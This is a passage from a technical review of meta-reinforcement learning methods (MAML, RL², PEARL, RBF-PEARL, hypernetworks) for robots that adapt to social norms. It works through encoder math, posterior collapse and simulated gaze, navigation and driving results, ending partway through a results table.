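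The constant $\alpha$ sets the step size. The outer loop chooses $\phi_0$ to make the policies *after* this step as good as possible. If a policy were just a passing distance, and the right distances in the family ranged from 0.8 to 2 metres, a starting point somewhere in between would need only a small change in either direction. MAML can keep improving on an unfamiliar task because its inner loop is ordinary RL, but it usually needs several episodes (complete runs of a task) to estimate the gradient. In Beck's kitchen, such a robot might touch a hot stove several times before learning not to.

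RL² ("Fast RL via Slow RL") uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step, the network updates its memory using the current state, the previous action and the previous reward. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it adapts only through its memory, which persists from one episode to the next. It can change its behaviour after a single bad experience, but it has no general learning procedure to fall back on and often does poorly on tasks outside the training family.

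*Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduces PEARL (probabilistic embeddings for actor-critic RL), which separates identifying the task from performing it. PEARL trains an encoder to turn observed transitions into a short list of numbers, $z$. The policy receives $z$ alongside the state, so the same network can behave differently depending on $z$. The robot should pass closer to people when $z$ represents the office's reward function than when it represents the care home's.

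### From transitions to a representation

A single transition can reveal a lot about a reward function. In the earlier example with only a goal and a social component, the direct route scored 0.8 on the first and −0.5 on the second. If the robot receives a reward of 0.54 there, the goal weight must satisfy

$$0.8\,w_g - 0.5\,(1 - w_g) = 0.54$$

and so it must be 0.8. With Ballou's five navigation components, four sufficiently different transitions would be enough in principle, because the weights add up to 1. The robot would not even have to hit anyone to find the collision weight, since it could work out the other four and subtract. But a robot that stays in one corner keeps getting nearly the same equation, so it has to move around.

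PEARL's encoder is a neural network that has to learn from training how rewards relate to states and actions, and which differences between tasks matter. It does not solve equations like these, and the numbers in $z$ need not be the reward weights. In the navigation experiments, $z$ has five dimensions and the reward has five components, but a dimension does not have to correspond to a single component.

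For each transition $c_n = (s_n, a_n, r_n, s'_n)$, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every dimension of $z$. These define a Gaussian, a bell curve that is narrow if the transition is informative and wide if it is not. PEARL then multiplies the curves:

$$q_\phi(z \mid c_{1:N}) \propto \prod_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}\big(z;\, \mu_n, \sigma_n^2\big)$$

The subscript $\phi$ now stands for the encoder's parameters. The product of Gaussians is another Gaussian once it has been rescaled, with variance and mean

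$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_{n} \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_{n} \frac{\mu_n}{\sigma_n^2}$$

Suppose one transition gives an estimate with mean 1 and variance 0.5, and another gives an estimate with mean 2 and variance 0.25. The reciprocals of the variances are 2 and 4, which add up to 6, so the combined variance is 1/6, or about 0.17, which is smaller than either variance alone. The combined mean is (2 × 1 + 4 × 2)/6, or about 1.67. It is closer to 2 because the second estimate is more precise.

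Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so shuffling the transitions does not change $z$. Their order isn't needed to identify the reward function, because in a Markov decision process earlier events don't affect how the parts of a transition relate.

Rakelly and colleagues tested how much this helps by replacing the encoder with a recurrent network, which reads transitions in sequence. On tasks where a simulated two-legged runner had to reach various speeds, the recurrent version performed about as well but trained more slowly. The product therefore seems to have sped up training without improving performance, at least on these tasks.

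Networks that read sequences do not reliably learn to ignore order. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested transformers, the type of network behind language models, on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. Order should not matter there either, but rearranging the history systematically changed the transformers' choices, even when they performed nearly as well as a standard Bayesian method. Designing the network to ignore order did not remove all the departures from Bayesian inference, so PEARL's product does not guarantee that its estimate of $z$ is right.

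One obvious weakness of the product is that it counts repeated information as new, because the encoder processes each transition separately. If a robot stands still for 200 steps and each transition yields a variance of 1, the combined variance is 0.005, although the 200 transitions contain hardly more information than the first. Training may compensate by making the encoder output wider curves, but the encoder still can't detect duplicates.

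Ignoring order also becomes a problem when the reward function changes. Run and Ding (2026) warn in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that old experience can mislead an agent after such a change. Suppose a robot keeps 200 transitions from a care home, each with a mean of −1, and adds 20 from an office, each with a mean of 1 and the same variance. The combined mean is −0.82, so the robot would still behave much as it did in the care home. With PEARL, someone has to clear the old transitions when the reward function changes.

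### The critic, the actor and the encoder

PEARL trains three networks together. The *actor* is the policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, z)$, which picks actions. The *critic* $Q_\theta(s, a, z)$ predicts the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ under the reward function that $z$ represents. The encoder supplies $z$ to both. The overall objective is

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\phi(z \mid c^\tau)}\big[R(\tau, z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z \mid c^\tau)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big]$$

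$R(\tau, z)$ is the return on task $\tau$ when the policy uses $z$, and $c^\tau$ is a set of transitions from that task. The second term penalises moving the estimate of $z$ away from a fixed starting distribution, the *prior* $p(z)$. Both papers print a plus sign in front of this term, but PEARL's training procedure adds it to a loss that it minimises, so it has to be subtracted from the return.

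In practice, the networks minimise three separate losses. The critic's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{critic} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_\theta(s,a,z) - (r + \gamma \bar{V}(s', \bar{z}))\big)^2\Big]$$

The return from now on should equal the reward on this step plus the discounted return from the next state. The critic's loss is the squared gap between the two sides. $\bar{V}$ is the value of the next state according to a *target network*, a separate network that keeps the critic from chasing its own changing predictions. A bar over $z$ means that this part of the formula does not send corrections back to the encoder. (The published versions leave out $\gamma$, but the underlying algorithm, soft actor-critic, discounts future rewards.)

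The actor's loss, again in simplified form, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{actor} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, \bar{z}) - Q_\theta(s, a, \bar{z})\big]$$

Minimising the first part discourages the actor from settling too firmly on a single action, so the robot keeps trying alternatives. Minimising the second part favours actions with a high predicted return. At the optimum, an action whose predicted return is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

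The encoder learns from the critic's mistakes, plus the penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{encoder} = \mathcal{L}_{critic} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z \mid c)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The delivery robot from the first section shows how the critic's errors help the encoder distinguish reward functions. The robot's short route had a return of 3.41 in the office and 0.18 in the care home. If $z$ were the same for both, the critic's best prediction would be about 1.8, which is off by about 1.6 in each setting. The critic can reduce this error only if the encoder gives the two reward functions different representations. If two reward functions lead to the same returns, representing them differently would not reduce the error, so the encoder does not need to distinguish them.

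Rakelly and colleagues also tried training the encoder to maximise the actor's returns directly, or to reconstruct states and rewards, but learning from the critic worked better. To reach the encoder, the corrections must pass back through a random draw of $z$, so PEARL writes the draw as $z = \mu + \sigma \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise from a standard Gaussian. With the mean and variance from the example above, a noise value of −1 gives a $z$ of about 1.26. The encoder doesn't control the noise, but training can still calculate how a change in $\mu$ or $\sigma$ would have affected the result.

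The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one distribution differs from another. The prior $p(z)$ is a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, so for one dimension the penalty is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

It is 0 if the estimate is the same as the prior, and about 1.87 for the example's mean of 1.67 and variance of 0.17. Training therefore penalizes the encoder for every precise or unusual estimate, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. Rakelly and colleagues intend this to keep irrelevant details of the training tasks out of $z$, so that the policy works on new tasks too. The penalty also keeps the estimates near the prior, which is useful because a robot in a new task starts with a $z$ drawn from the prior. If the penalty is too large for what a dimension contributes, the encoder may stop using that dimension, which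 is one way posterior collapse can happen.

### Old data for the policy, recent data for the encoder

*On-policy* methods learn only from data the current policy has just collected, and discard it after each round of updates. *Off-policy* methods store transitions in a replay buffer and reuse them, even if a very different policy collected them. MAML and RL² in their usual forms are on-policy. Ballou and colleagues chose PEARL because it is off-policy. They knew of only one earlier study of meta-RL in social robotics, and its on-policy method needed a lot of interaction before the robot performed acceptably.

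The actor and critic can learn from old data because a recorded transition stays valid after the policy changes. If a robot turned left in front of a person and got a reward of −0.3, that is the reward for turning left in that state under that reward function. The critic's loss depends only on what followed from the action, so it doesn't matter how skilled the robot was at the time.

The encoder, by contrast, has to work with whatever data the robot collects when it starts a new task. By then the robot is fully trained and moves smoothly, so an encoder that has learned mostly from early mistakes, with many collisions and few arrivals, may misinterpret the data. Rakelly and colleagues therefore train the encoder only on recent transitions, collected anew after every 1,000 training updates, and train the actor and critic on the whole buffer. When they also let the encoder draw on the whole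 buffer, performance fell significantly. Strictly current data would match the conditions in a new task even more closely, but recent data worked as well and was more efficient.

### Meta-training and adaptation

Meta-training alternates between collecting data and updating the networks:

1. For each training task, the robot draws a $z$ from the prior and acts on it. It stores the transitions, with the rewards for that task, in a buffer of their own.
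2. The encoder estimates $z$ from some of these transitions. The robot draws a new $z$ from the estimate, acts on that, and adds to the buffer. It repeats this for a set number of rounds.
3. For each task, the algorithm takes one batch of recent transitions for the encoder and a separate batch from the whole buffer for the actor and critic. It draws a $z$, calculates the three losses, adds them up over the tasks and adjusts the networks.
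4. After many such updates, the robot goes back to collecting data.

All this happens before anyone has chosen a reward function for the new setting, and it accounts for nearly all of the training. Ballou and colleagues trained their navigation policies for about six million simulated steps, or 30,000 times as many as the robot then takes to adapt.

The robot adapts to a new reward function without changing any network weights. The designer writes the new function, and the robot draws a $z$ from the prior and acts on it for 200 steps. A program calculates the new reward for each step from the recorded states and actions, so nobody has to score the robot by hand. The encoder turns the 200 transitions into an estimate of $z$, which the policy uses from then on. Ballou's paper describes this estimate in two ways, once as a plain average of the encoder's means and once as a random draw from the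 combined Gaussian. The choice can matter because the plain average ignores how precise each guess was. In the example with two guesses, it gives 1.5 rather than 1.67.

During the 200 steps, the robot acts on a $z$ from the prior, so its movements do not depend on the new reward function. A designer with ten candidate reward functions could therefore record the steps once, calculate ten sets of rewards and get ten representations, though the paper does not discuss this. The robot would still have to act on each representation before people could judge the result.

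Rakelly and colleagues instead have the robot repeatedly draw a $z$, keep it for a whole episode, add the new transitions to the old ones, and update the estimate from which it draws the next $z$. In effect, the robot tries out one hypothesis about the task at a time. They tested their method, PEARL, on a simulated point robot that had to find a hidden goal on a semicircle and received a reward only when it was close enough to the goal. PEARL began to adapt after an average of five trajectories. A version without randomness in $z$ could not solve the task, because it could not commit to one possible goal and then another. The robot received more frequent rewards during meta-training, which made the test easier.

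Beck and colleagues explain why this way of exploring can be wasteful. Suppose their robot chef has to find a stove somewhere along a curved counter. The best plan is to walk along the counter until the stove turns up. A chef that explores like PEARL instead picks one possible location, goes straight there, and picks another in the next episode, because its policy always acts as if the stove's location were known.

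The weakness probably matters little for the reward functions in Ballou's navigation tasks, where the distance to the goal and to the nearest person affects the reward on almost every step. It would matter more for a rule that rarely applies, such as knocking before entering a room. If the robot doesn't reach a door during its 200 steps, the transitions contain no evidence about that rule.

### The 2019 result and what followed

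PEARL became popular largely because it needed less data for meta-training. Rakelly and colleagues compared it with RL² and two methods from the MAML family on six simulated locomotion benchmarks, such as making a four-legged robot walk to various places. The tasks varied in walking direction, speed or goal in five of the benchmarks, and in the robot's physical properties in the sixth. PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer samples during meta-training and ended with 50 to 100% better performance on five of the six benchmarks.

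Ballou and colleagues cite the 20- to 100-fold figure as a saving in the observations needed to learn a *new* task, but the experiment measured the data used for meta-training. That saving lowers the cost of simulation, though it does not show that a robot on a ward can adapt with a hundredth of the experience another method would need. The benchmarks also contained no people, and two of them had only two tasks each, walking forwards and walking backwards.

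Later methods adapt faster than PEARL. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) compares it with VariBAD, which combines a recurrent encoder with a probabilistic $z$. VariBAD gives the policy the mean and variance of $z$ instead of a random draw, so the policy can account for its uncertainty when exploring. Its encoder learns by predicting rewards and next states. On simulated locomotion tasks, VariBAD adapted within a single episode, while PEARL could not solve some of the tasks within two episodes. PEARL still needed fewer samples for meta-training.

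The field has since moved towards transformers and larger task families. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which Hoppmann and Scholz treat as the high point of this line of work, trained on a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world and adapts to new ones about as quickly as people do. Researchers now often use the term *in-context reinforcement learning* for cases where a network with fixed weights improves as its record of recent experience grows. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea back to RL². The early networks did well only on tasks similar to those in training, and one hypothesis is that they identified the nearest training task and acted as if they were in it. Newer networks generalise further, but researchers do not yet fully understand why. According to *Reward Is Enough* (2025), most of this work still uses small models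 trained from scratch for games or robotics, though some researchers have begun to use pretrained language models.

Matching a new task to similar training tasks may be enough for a robot that only has to adjust how it weighs a few reward components. Hoppmann and Scholz argue that large general agents are often excessive for narrow task families, especially on devices with little computing power, and that methods such as PEARL remain useful where data is scarce. Ballou's actor and critic have three layers of 300 units each, which is small enough to run on almost any robot. But this approach requires someone to choose the task family in advance, and the encoder will have no representation for a norm that none of the family's reward functions expresses.

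## When the representation loses information, and the layer added to help

In PEARL, the policy receives information about the reward function only through $z$. If two reward functions have the same $z$, the robot behaves the same way under both, even if people in the two settings want different things. Ballou and colleagues found that PEARL's encoder stopped using some dimensions of $z$ during training, a failure known as *posterior collapse*. The posterior is the encoder's estimate of $z$ after processing some transitions. In a collapsed dimension, this estimate does not depend on the transitions and usually matches the prior.

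### How to spot a collapsed dimension

Calculating the KL divergence separately for each dimension can reveal collapse. If the estimate in a dimension always equals the prior, the divergence in that dimension is 0 and it carries no information about the reward function.

Ballou and colleagues measured this in a simulated robot head whose reward function has three components: keeping people in view, keeping the speaker in view, and avoiding large movements. Their $z$ also had three dimensions. Across 100 training tasks, the encoder's means had a standard deviation of 3.676 in the first dimension, but 0.006 in the second and 0.003 in the third. By the KL formula in the previous section, a standard deviation of 3.676 implies an average divergence of at least 6.8, while a standard deviation of 0.006 around the prior's mean adds only about 0.00002.

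The paper also gives average means of about 1.01 for the two collapsed dimensions, which is odd because the prior's mean is 0. A constant mean of 1.01 would add about 0.51 to the KL penalty without giving the policy any information, so training should have removed it. The prior's variance is 1, so these figures may be variances. The paper's KL divergence plots show the collapse either way.

Losing one of the three dimensions should do no harm, because the three reward weights add up to 1, so any two of them determine the third. Losing two is a problem, because the possible reward functions form a triangle, with a corner for each component, and the encoder has to squeeze it onto a line. The trained encoder put tasks with a high weight on seeing people at one end of the line, tasks with a high weight on avoiding movement at the other, and tasks with a high weight on the speaker in the middle.

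This arrangement forces some very different tasks to share a representation. Suppose a designer starts with a reward for seeing people and gradually shifts all the weight to avoiding movement, without ever rewarding the robot for looking at the speaker. The representation moves from one end of the line to the other, so it must pass through the value for a reward function that scores *only* looking at the speaker. At that point, the policy can't distinguish that reward function from the designer's mix of seeing people and avoiding movement.

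It is less clear why the encoder dropped the second dimension it needed. The KL penalty may have outweighed what that dimension contributed. Ballou and colleagues list several causes that others have found in variational methods, including local optima and the training objective, but do not establish which one applied here. Lowering $\beta$, the strength of the penalty, might help, at some risk of overfitting to the training tasks. Ballou and colleagues do not report trying this.

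### The gap to a policy with the true weights

To see how much performance PEARL was losing, Ballou and colleagues trained an "Oracle", a policy that receives the true reward weights instead of a learned $z$. The Oracle performed better than PEARL on the gaze task, but they only plot the gap and do not state its size.

Collapse is probably not the only reason for the gap. The Oracle has exact weights from the start of training, while PEARL's policy has to learn from a $z$ whose meaning changes as the encoder learns. PEARL also draws $z$ at random from the encoder's estimate during training, so the two collapsed dimensions add noise that the policy must learn to ignore. The gap therefore shows roughly how much a better representation could improve performance, but not how much of the loss comes from missing information.

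### A layer of bell-shaped units

Ballou and colleagues did not try to stop the collapse. They added a layer of radial basis functions (RBFs) between $z$ and the actor and critic, and called the result RBF-PEARL. The layer replaces each dimension $z_i$ with several numbers, one from each unit:

$$\tilde{z}_{i,j} = e^{-\delta_{i,j}\,(z_i - c_{i,j})^2}$$

Unit $j$ has a centre $c_{i,j}$, where its activation is 1. The activation falls towards 0 on both sides, and a larger scaling factor $\delta_{i,j}$ makes it fall faster. Training can adjust both the centres and the scaling factors.

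For example, the first dimension could have three units, with centres at −4, 0 and 4. Setting $\delta = \ln 2 / 4$, or about 0.17, gives each of two neighbouring units an activation of 0.5 midway between their centres.

| $z_1$ | Unit centred at −4 | Unit centred at 0 | Unit centred at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

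Suppose the tasks about looking at the speaker lie around $z_1 = 0$. With $z_1$ alone, the policy has to learn two boundaries to pick them out, such as −2 and 2. No weighted sum of $z_1$ and a constant can do this, because it either rises or falls along the whole line. With the RBF layer, the policy only has to check whether the middle unit's activation is above 0.5.

An ordinary neural network can also learn two boundaries, so the layer at most makes the policy easier to learn.

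### Why the layer helps

RBF-PEARL outscored PEARL in all four of Ballou's simulated tasks. Because the RBF layer makes the actor and critic larger, the main comparison used a version of PEARL with an ordinary extra layer that had as many outputs. This ordinary layer made little difference in three of the tasks. In navigation, it raised the average return from 253 to 297, and the RBF layer raised it to 344. About half of RBF-PEARL's improvement over the original PEARL in navigation could therefore come from having a larger network.

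Ballou and colleagues then looked for the reason in the gaze task, using three units per dimension to make the results easier to visualise. They found that adding the layer had not led the encoder to learn a better $z$. The spreads were 3.507, 0.009 and 0.032, so the same two dimensions had collapsed, and the tasks lay along the first dimension in the same order, but mirrored. They also froze the encoders from PEARL and RBF-PEARL and trained a new actor and critic on each. The new policies learned at about the same speed and performed equally well.

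The layer delayed collapse by about 400,000 training steps, and the first dimension also took longer to settle. The delay might have led the robot to explore more during training, but Ballou and colleagues think it mattered little.

That left the layer's output as the likely explanation. After training, one unit responded mainly to tasks about seeing people, another to tasks about the speaker, and a third to tasks about avoiding movement. Ballou and colleagues believe this helped the actor and critic learn a different behaviour for each kind of task, but they call this explanation "only an intuition".

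This explanation seems plausible, but they reached it mainly by elimination and on a single task. They do not report a more direct test, which would be to freeze one encoder and train policies on it with and without the RBF layer. Neither the encoder nor the timing of its collapse could then explain a difference between the policies.

### How many units, and whether to train them

The best number of units per dimension was 9 in both versions of the gaze task and 12 in a driving task. Performance fell with more units, which Ballou and colleagues suggest may be due to overfitting on the training tasks. For navigation they used 5 units per dimension and do not report trying other numbers. Because $z$ has five dimensions in navigation and three in the gaze task, the policy receives 25 numbers, close to the 27 in the gaze task.

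They also tried a layer with fixed units, spaced evenly over the range of $z$ and scaled by the half-activation rule from the example above. Training the units instead raised the average return by about 1% in the gaze task with weighted sums, 5% in the gaze task with non-linear reward functions, and 7% in navigation. In the driving task, the fixed units did 11% better. Each version had only five training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

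Even with fixed units, the policy outperformed PEARL in every task and achieved more than half of the improvement that trained units gave. So the layer can help without learning a unit for each kind of task. Spreading $z$ over several overlapping units seems to give most of the benefit, which supports the simpler part of Ballou's explanation, that the expanded representation is easier to use.

### Information the layer can't restore

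The RBF layer computes its output from $z$ alone, so two reward functions with the same $z$ also have the same expanded representation, however many units the layer has. The layer helps the policy use the dimension that still carries information, but it cannot recover the information lost in the others. Ballou and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fix the poor representation.

This loss of information could confuse someone choosing a reward function. Staff might ask for more attention to the speaker, and the designer might change the weights but see no change in the robot's behaviour. The designer might well conclude that the robot can't do what staff asked, or that the weights don't matter, when the encoder has given the old and new reward functions the same representation. The designer can easily check for this by comparing the two representations before anyone watches the robot.

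It is unclear how common the problem is. Ballou and colleagues report noticing collapse in several scenarios, but they give detailed measurements only for the gaze task. In navigation, the designer has four free weights, so more information can be lost.

### Training the encoder to predict rewards

A more direct remedy is to change what the encoder learns from. *Variational autoencoders*, which inspired PEARL's encoder, compress data and learn by reconstructing it. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025) explains that PEARL replaces this reconstruction loss with the critic's loss. VariBAD, the recurrent method from the previous section, instead trains its encoder to predict rewards and next states.

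Predicting rewards gives the encoder a clear training signal for separating tasks like the two that the gaze robot confused. Suppose that on one step the reward components are 1 for seeing people, 2 for the speaker, and −4 for movement. A reward function that scores only the speaker gives 2, and an equal mix of the other two gives −1.5. If both tasks have the same $z$, the best single prediction is 0.25, which is wrong by 1.75 in each case. The critic would also make errors if the tasks shared a $z$, but its target includes an estimate of future rewards that keeps changing during training, while the reward for a recorded step stays the same.

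Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025) take this approach with CRAFT, a method they present in *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that PEARL's encoder may overfit to the current policy because the two are trained together. CRAFT's transformer encoder instead learns separately from the policy, only by predicting rewards and next states. On ML10, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm trains on ten kinds of manipulation and is tested on five others, CRAFT adapted faster and generalised better than the methods they compared it with.

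CRAFT's encoder also takes only states and rewards as input, not the robot's actions. This could be a problem for norms about how a robot does something, if the state doesn't capture how it was done. The encoder would probably still work for the gaze robot, since the head's positions before and after a step show how far it moved.

Reconstruction worked less well for PEARL than learning from the critic when Rakelly and colleagues tried both. It can also fill $z$ with details that don't affect what the robot should do. CRAFT keeps the KL penalty, so its dimensions could still collapse if they improve the predictions too little.

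*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the encoder without reconstruction, together with a model of how the world changes that predicts future states in compressed form. The method learns from recorded data alone. It kept the representation from collapsing and generalised better to new tasks, though the experiments did not include camera images.

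### Letting the representation generate the policy

Other researchers have changed how the policy uses $z$. PEARL simply appends $z$ to the state, so each unit in the policy's first layer computes a weighted sum of the form

$$W_s\, s + W_z\, z + b$$

Changing $z$ shifts this sum by a constant but does not affect $W_s$, the response to the state. Suppose a simple policy turns the robot away from a person by an amount that depends on how close they are. In the care home, the turn should increase more steeply as the robot gets closer. But with this formula, $z$ can only add a fixed amount to every turn, even when nobody is near. Later layers can get around this restriction, but they must learn to do so.

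A *hypernetwork*, which takes $z$ and outputs the policy's weights, avoids the restriction. The sum becomes $W(z)\,s + b(z)$, so the policy can respond to distance differently in the care home and the office.

Keynan, Sarafian and Kraus (2021), in *Recomposing the Reinforcement Learning Building Blocks with Hypernetworks*, tested this design with PEARL on simulated running tasks. The hypernetwork version's final performance was 15% better than the ordinary version's, and it matched that version's final score in 70% fewer training steps. In one test, the robot trained on target speeds of up to 2.5 and was then tested on speeds between 2.5 and 3. The hypernetwork did slightly worse on the training speeds but better on the new ones. Keynan and colleagues used $z$ to generate only the policy's weights and fed it to the critic as an ordinary input, because sending the encoder's corrections back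 through an additional network hampered training.

The hypernetwork in these experiments was large, with about 9 million weights, but it need not slow down a robot on a ward. Since $z$ stays fixed after adaptation, the robot could generate its policy once and then run only the policy network, which is much smaller.

Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2022), in *Hypernetworks in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, added a hypernetwork to VariBAD. On a task where a robot arm picks up an object and places it at a goal, success rose from 4.4% to 42.9%. This probably overstates the benefit, because VariBAD's creators had reported 29% without a hypernetwork, which Beck and colleagues could not reproduce. On ML10, success on new tasks rose from 10.2% to 23.9%, while success on the training tasks stayed about the same, so the hypernetwork seems to have improved generalisation rather than learning overall.

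Hypernetworks are sensitive to their starting weights, and with the usual choices they often failed to learn. The 2022 study solved this by starting with a hypernetwork that generates the same policy for every $z$ and letting training introduce the differences. The study also tested FiLM, a simpler design in which $z$ only scales and shifts the activations in each layer. With suitable starting weights, FiLM reached 34.2% on the robot arm task, so generating every weight may not be necessary.

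A hypernetwork may make a separate estimate of the task unnecessary. Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, trained a recurrent network and a hypernetwork together to maximise return, with no objective for identifying or reconstructing the task. This design had the highest returns overall, though not on a benchmark where 65 physical properties of a walking robot varied. Adding an objective for identifying the task lowered returns on a grid navigation task. These results are evidence against reconstruction as a general remedy. However, the method is on-policy, so it lacks the data efficiency that led Ballou and colleagues to choose PEARL.

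Researchers still disagree about the best design. Soufi Enavati and colleagues prefer to append the representation to the state because this approach is simple and robust. *Learning Adaptive Multi-Task Guidance, Navigation, and Control via Hypernetworks* (2026) instead uses a hypernetwork to handle conflicting objectives for robots in microgravity. *DCoPilot* (2026) uses one to generate policies for data centres from their operating conditions and reward parameters. This hypernetwork can produce a policy for a new specification without further training, by interpolating between those it has learned.

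Ballou and colleagues did not compare their RBF layer with a hypernetwork or FiLM. Both would have the same limit with PEARL's collapsed $z$, since neither can generate different policies from identical representations. A hypernetwork that receives the reward parameters directly, as in DCoPilot, does not depend on an encoder to preserve them.

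## Simulation results for gaze, navigation and driving

Ballou and colleagues tested PEARL and RBF-PEARL in three simulated environments. In the first, a robot head decides where to look. In the second, a robot crosses a room with five people in it. The third is a driving task with no people, which they added to test the methods on more complicated reward functions.

In each experiment, the robot trained on 100 random reward functions and then had 200 steps to adapt to each of 20 new ones from the same family. Its score was the return over the one episode after adaptation, averaged over five repeats of the whole training.

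The test tasks come from the same family as the training tasks, so a good score shows that the robot can adapt to reward functions that lie between those it has practised. The gaps between practised reward functions can be small. In the gaze environment, a weighted-sum reward function has three weights that add up to 1. If all combinations are equally likely, the weights of a new reward function will usually be within a few hundredths of those in some training task. The gaps are wider in navigation, where there are five weights.

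Neither environment tests the robot on a reward function with a component it has never encountered, such as a penalty for blocking a doorway. Ballou and colleagues acknowledge that PEARL may perform poorly in unfamiliar environments because its representation may miss what matters there. They expect the RBF layer to help with this but did not test whether it does.

### A robot head that decides where to look

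The head faces a scene 2 units wide and 1 unit high, but its camera covers a window of 0.4 by 0.3 units, or 6% of the scene. For each of 18 points on a person's body, such as the nose or the left shoulder, the head receives a coarse map of where in the window that point probably is. Its hearing covers the whole scene, and a grid of 14 by 8 cells gives the probability of a speaker in each direction. The head can therefore hear somebody it can't see, and has to decide whether to turn.

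The visual component rewards having people in view:

$$R_{\text{vis}} = \sum_{p} \left(2 - e^{-t_p}\right)$$

The sum runs over everyone whose face is in the window, and $t_p$ is the time since the head last saw person $p$. A person who stays in view adds about 1 point per step, and one who reappears after a long absence adds almost 2. Ballou and colleagues wanted the head to check on people it had seen before, but a plain count of people would teach it to find one person and follow them.

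The audio component rewards looking at whoever is speaking:

$$R_{\text{aud}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if nobody speaks} \\ -0.5 & \text{if the speakers are out of view} \\ 2n & \text{if } n \text{ speakers are in view} \end{cases}$$

The movement component should discourage large and abrupt movements, which look unnatural in company:

$$R_{\text{mov}} = -16\sqrt{a_{\text{pan}}^2 + a_{\text{tilt}}^2}$$

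Here $a_{\text{pan}}$ and $a_{\text{tilt}}$ are the speeds at which the head turns sideways and up or down, each between −1 and 1.

As written, this formula penalises large turns but not abrupt ones. The penalty is proportional to speed, so turning the head twice as fast doubles the penalty per step but halves the number of steps. At full speed the view shifts sideways by 0.16 units per step, so turning by the width of the window takes 2.5 steps at 16 points each, for a total penalty of 40 points. A slower turn over the same distance has the same total penalty. Squaring the speed in the formula would favour slow turns.

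By the same figures, having one speaker in view rather than out of view is worth 2.5 points per step. If the weights are equal, turning by the width of the window to look at a speaker increases the total reward only if that person talks for more than 16 steps. Glancing back at somebody quiet adds about 1 point, once. The robot would therefore keep turning its head to check on two people who stand that far apart only if the visual weight were about 40 times the movement weight, and few random combinations of weights have a ratio that high.

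Ballou and colleagues built two task families from these components. In the first, each reward function is a weighted sum with random weights. In the second, each is a small neural network with random weights that maps the three component scores to a reward. The networks have one to three layers, with four to six units per layer. About a quarter have no activation function, so they still compute weighted sums, though perhaps with negative weights. A random network may well reward the head for ignoring speakers or for twitching, so few of these reward functions are likely to match a norm that anybody holds. The second family is still a good test of whether the encoder can identify complicated reward functions.

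### A room with five people

For navigation, Ballou and colleagues used the empty 15 by 10 metre room and the five reward components described earlier. The robot always starts near one end of the room and has its first target near the other, at least 12 metres away. Each of the five people walks towards their own random target. Their movements follow a social force model, which moves them as if forces pulled them towards their targets and pushed them away from each other.

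In Ballou and colleagues' navigation simulation, the robot knows the exact position, velocity and orientation of everyone in the room. On a hospital ward, it would have to estimate these from its sensors, and it would lose sight of people behind beds, trolleys and each other. In *Learning Socially Appropriate Robot Approaching Behavior Toward Groups using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated robot both with exact positions and with camera images, and treated the version with exact positions as an upper bound on performance. Ballou and colleagues' navigation scores are also best read as an upper bound. They list sensor noise, hidden people and limited views as problems for future research.

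The simulation is also easier than real conditions in other ways. Five people in 150 square metres is sparse compared with a busy hospital corridor. The robot can turn at up to 15 radians per second, or more than two full turns, which would alarm most patients. Simulated walkers of this kind don't get startled or stop to stare. As Gao and colleagues point out, physics simulators can use well-understood laws, but human behaviour is less predictable.

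### Driving without people

In the driving task, an agent with momentum moves through a flat scene for 200 steps and controls only its steering. If it leaves the scene on one side, it reappears on the opposite side. The scene contains three markers, and the reward depends on the agent's distance $d_k$ from each:

$$R = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} \max_j \; e^{-(d_k - \mu_{k,j})^2 / \sigma_{k,j}}$$

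In effect, each marker has one or two rings around it, and the agent earns points while it is on a ring. Each ring has radius $\mu$, and $\sigma$ determines its width. The rings differ between tasks, but the three markers always count equally.

This makes the driving task a useful complement to navigation, even though it doesn't involve social norms. The agent learns little about a narrow ring unless it drives near one during the 200 adaptation steps. Similarly, a robot can't learn whether to knock if it never reaches a door.

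### The scores

The table gives the average return on the test tasks at the end of meta-training, with the standard deviation over the five runs. PEARL here is the version with the added ordinary layer. RL² (which adapts through its memory) and MAML (which adapts through further training) had as many meta-training steps as PEARL. The last column, calculated from percentages in the paper, gives the return for soft actor-critic (SAC), the ordinary RL algorithm inside PEARL, when trained from scratch on each test task for 200 steps.

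| Task family | RBF-PEARL | PEARL | RL² | MAML | SAC, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze, weighted sums | 549 ± 5 | 516 ± 10 | −89 ± 90 | −99 ± 61 | about 420 |
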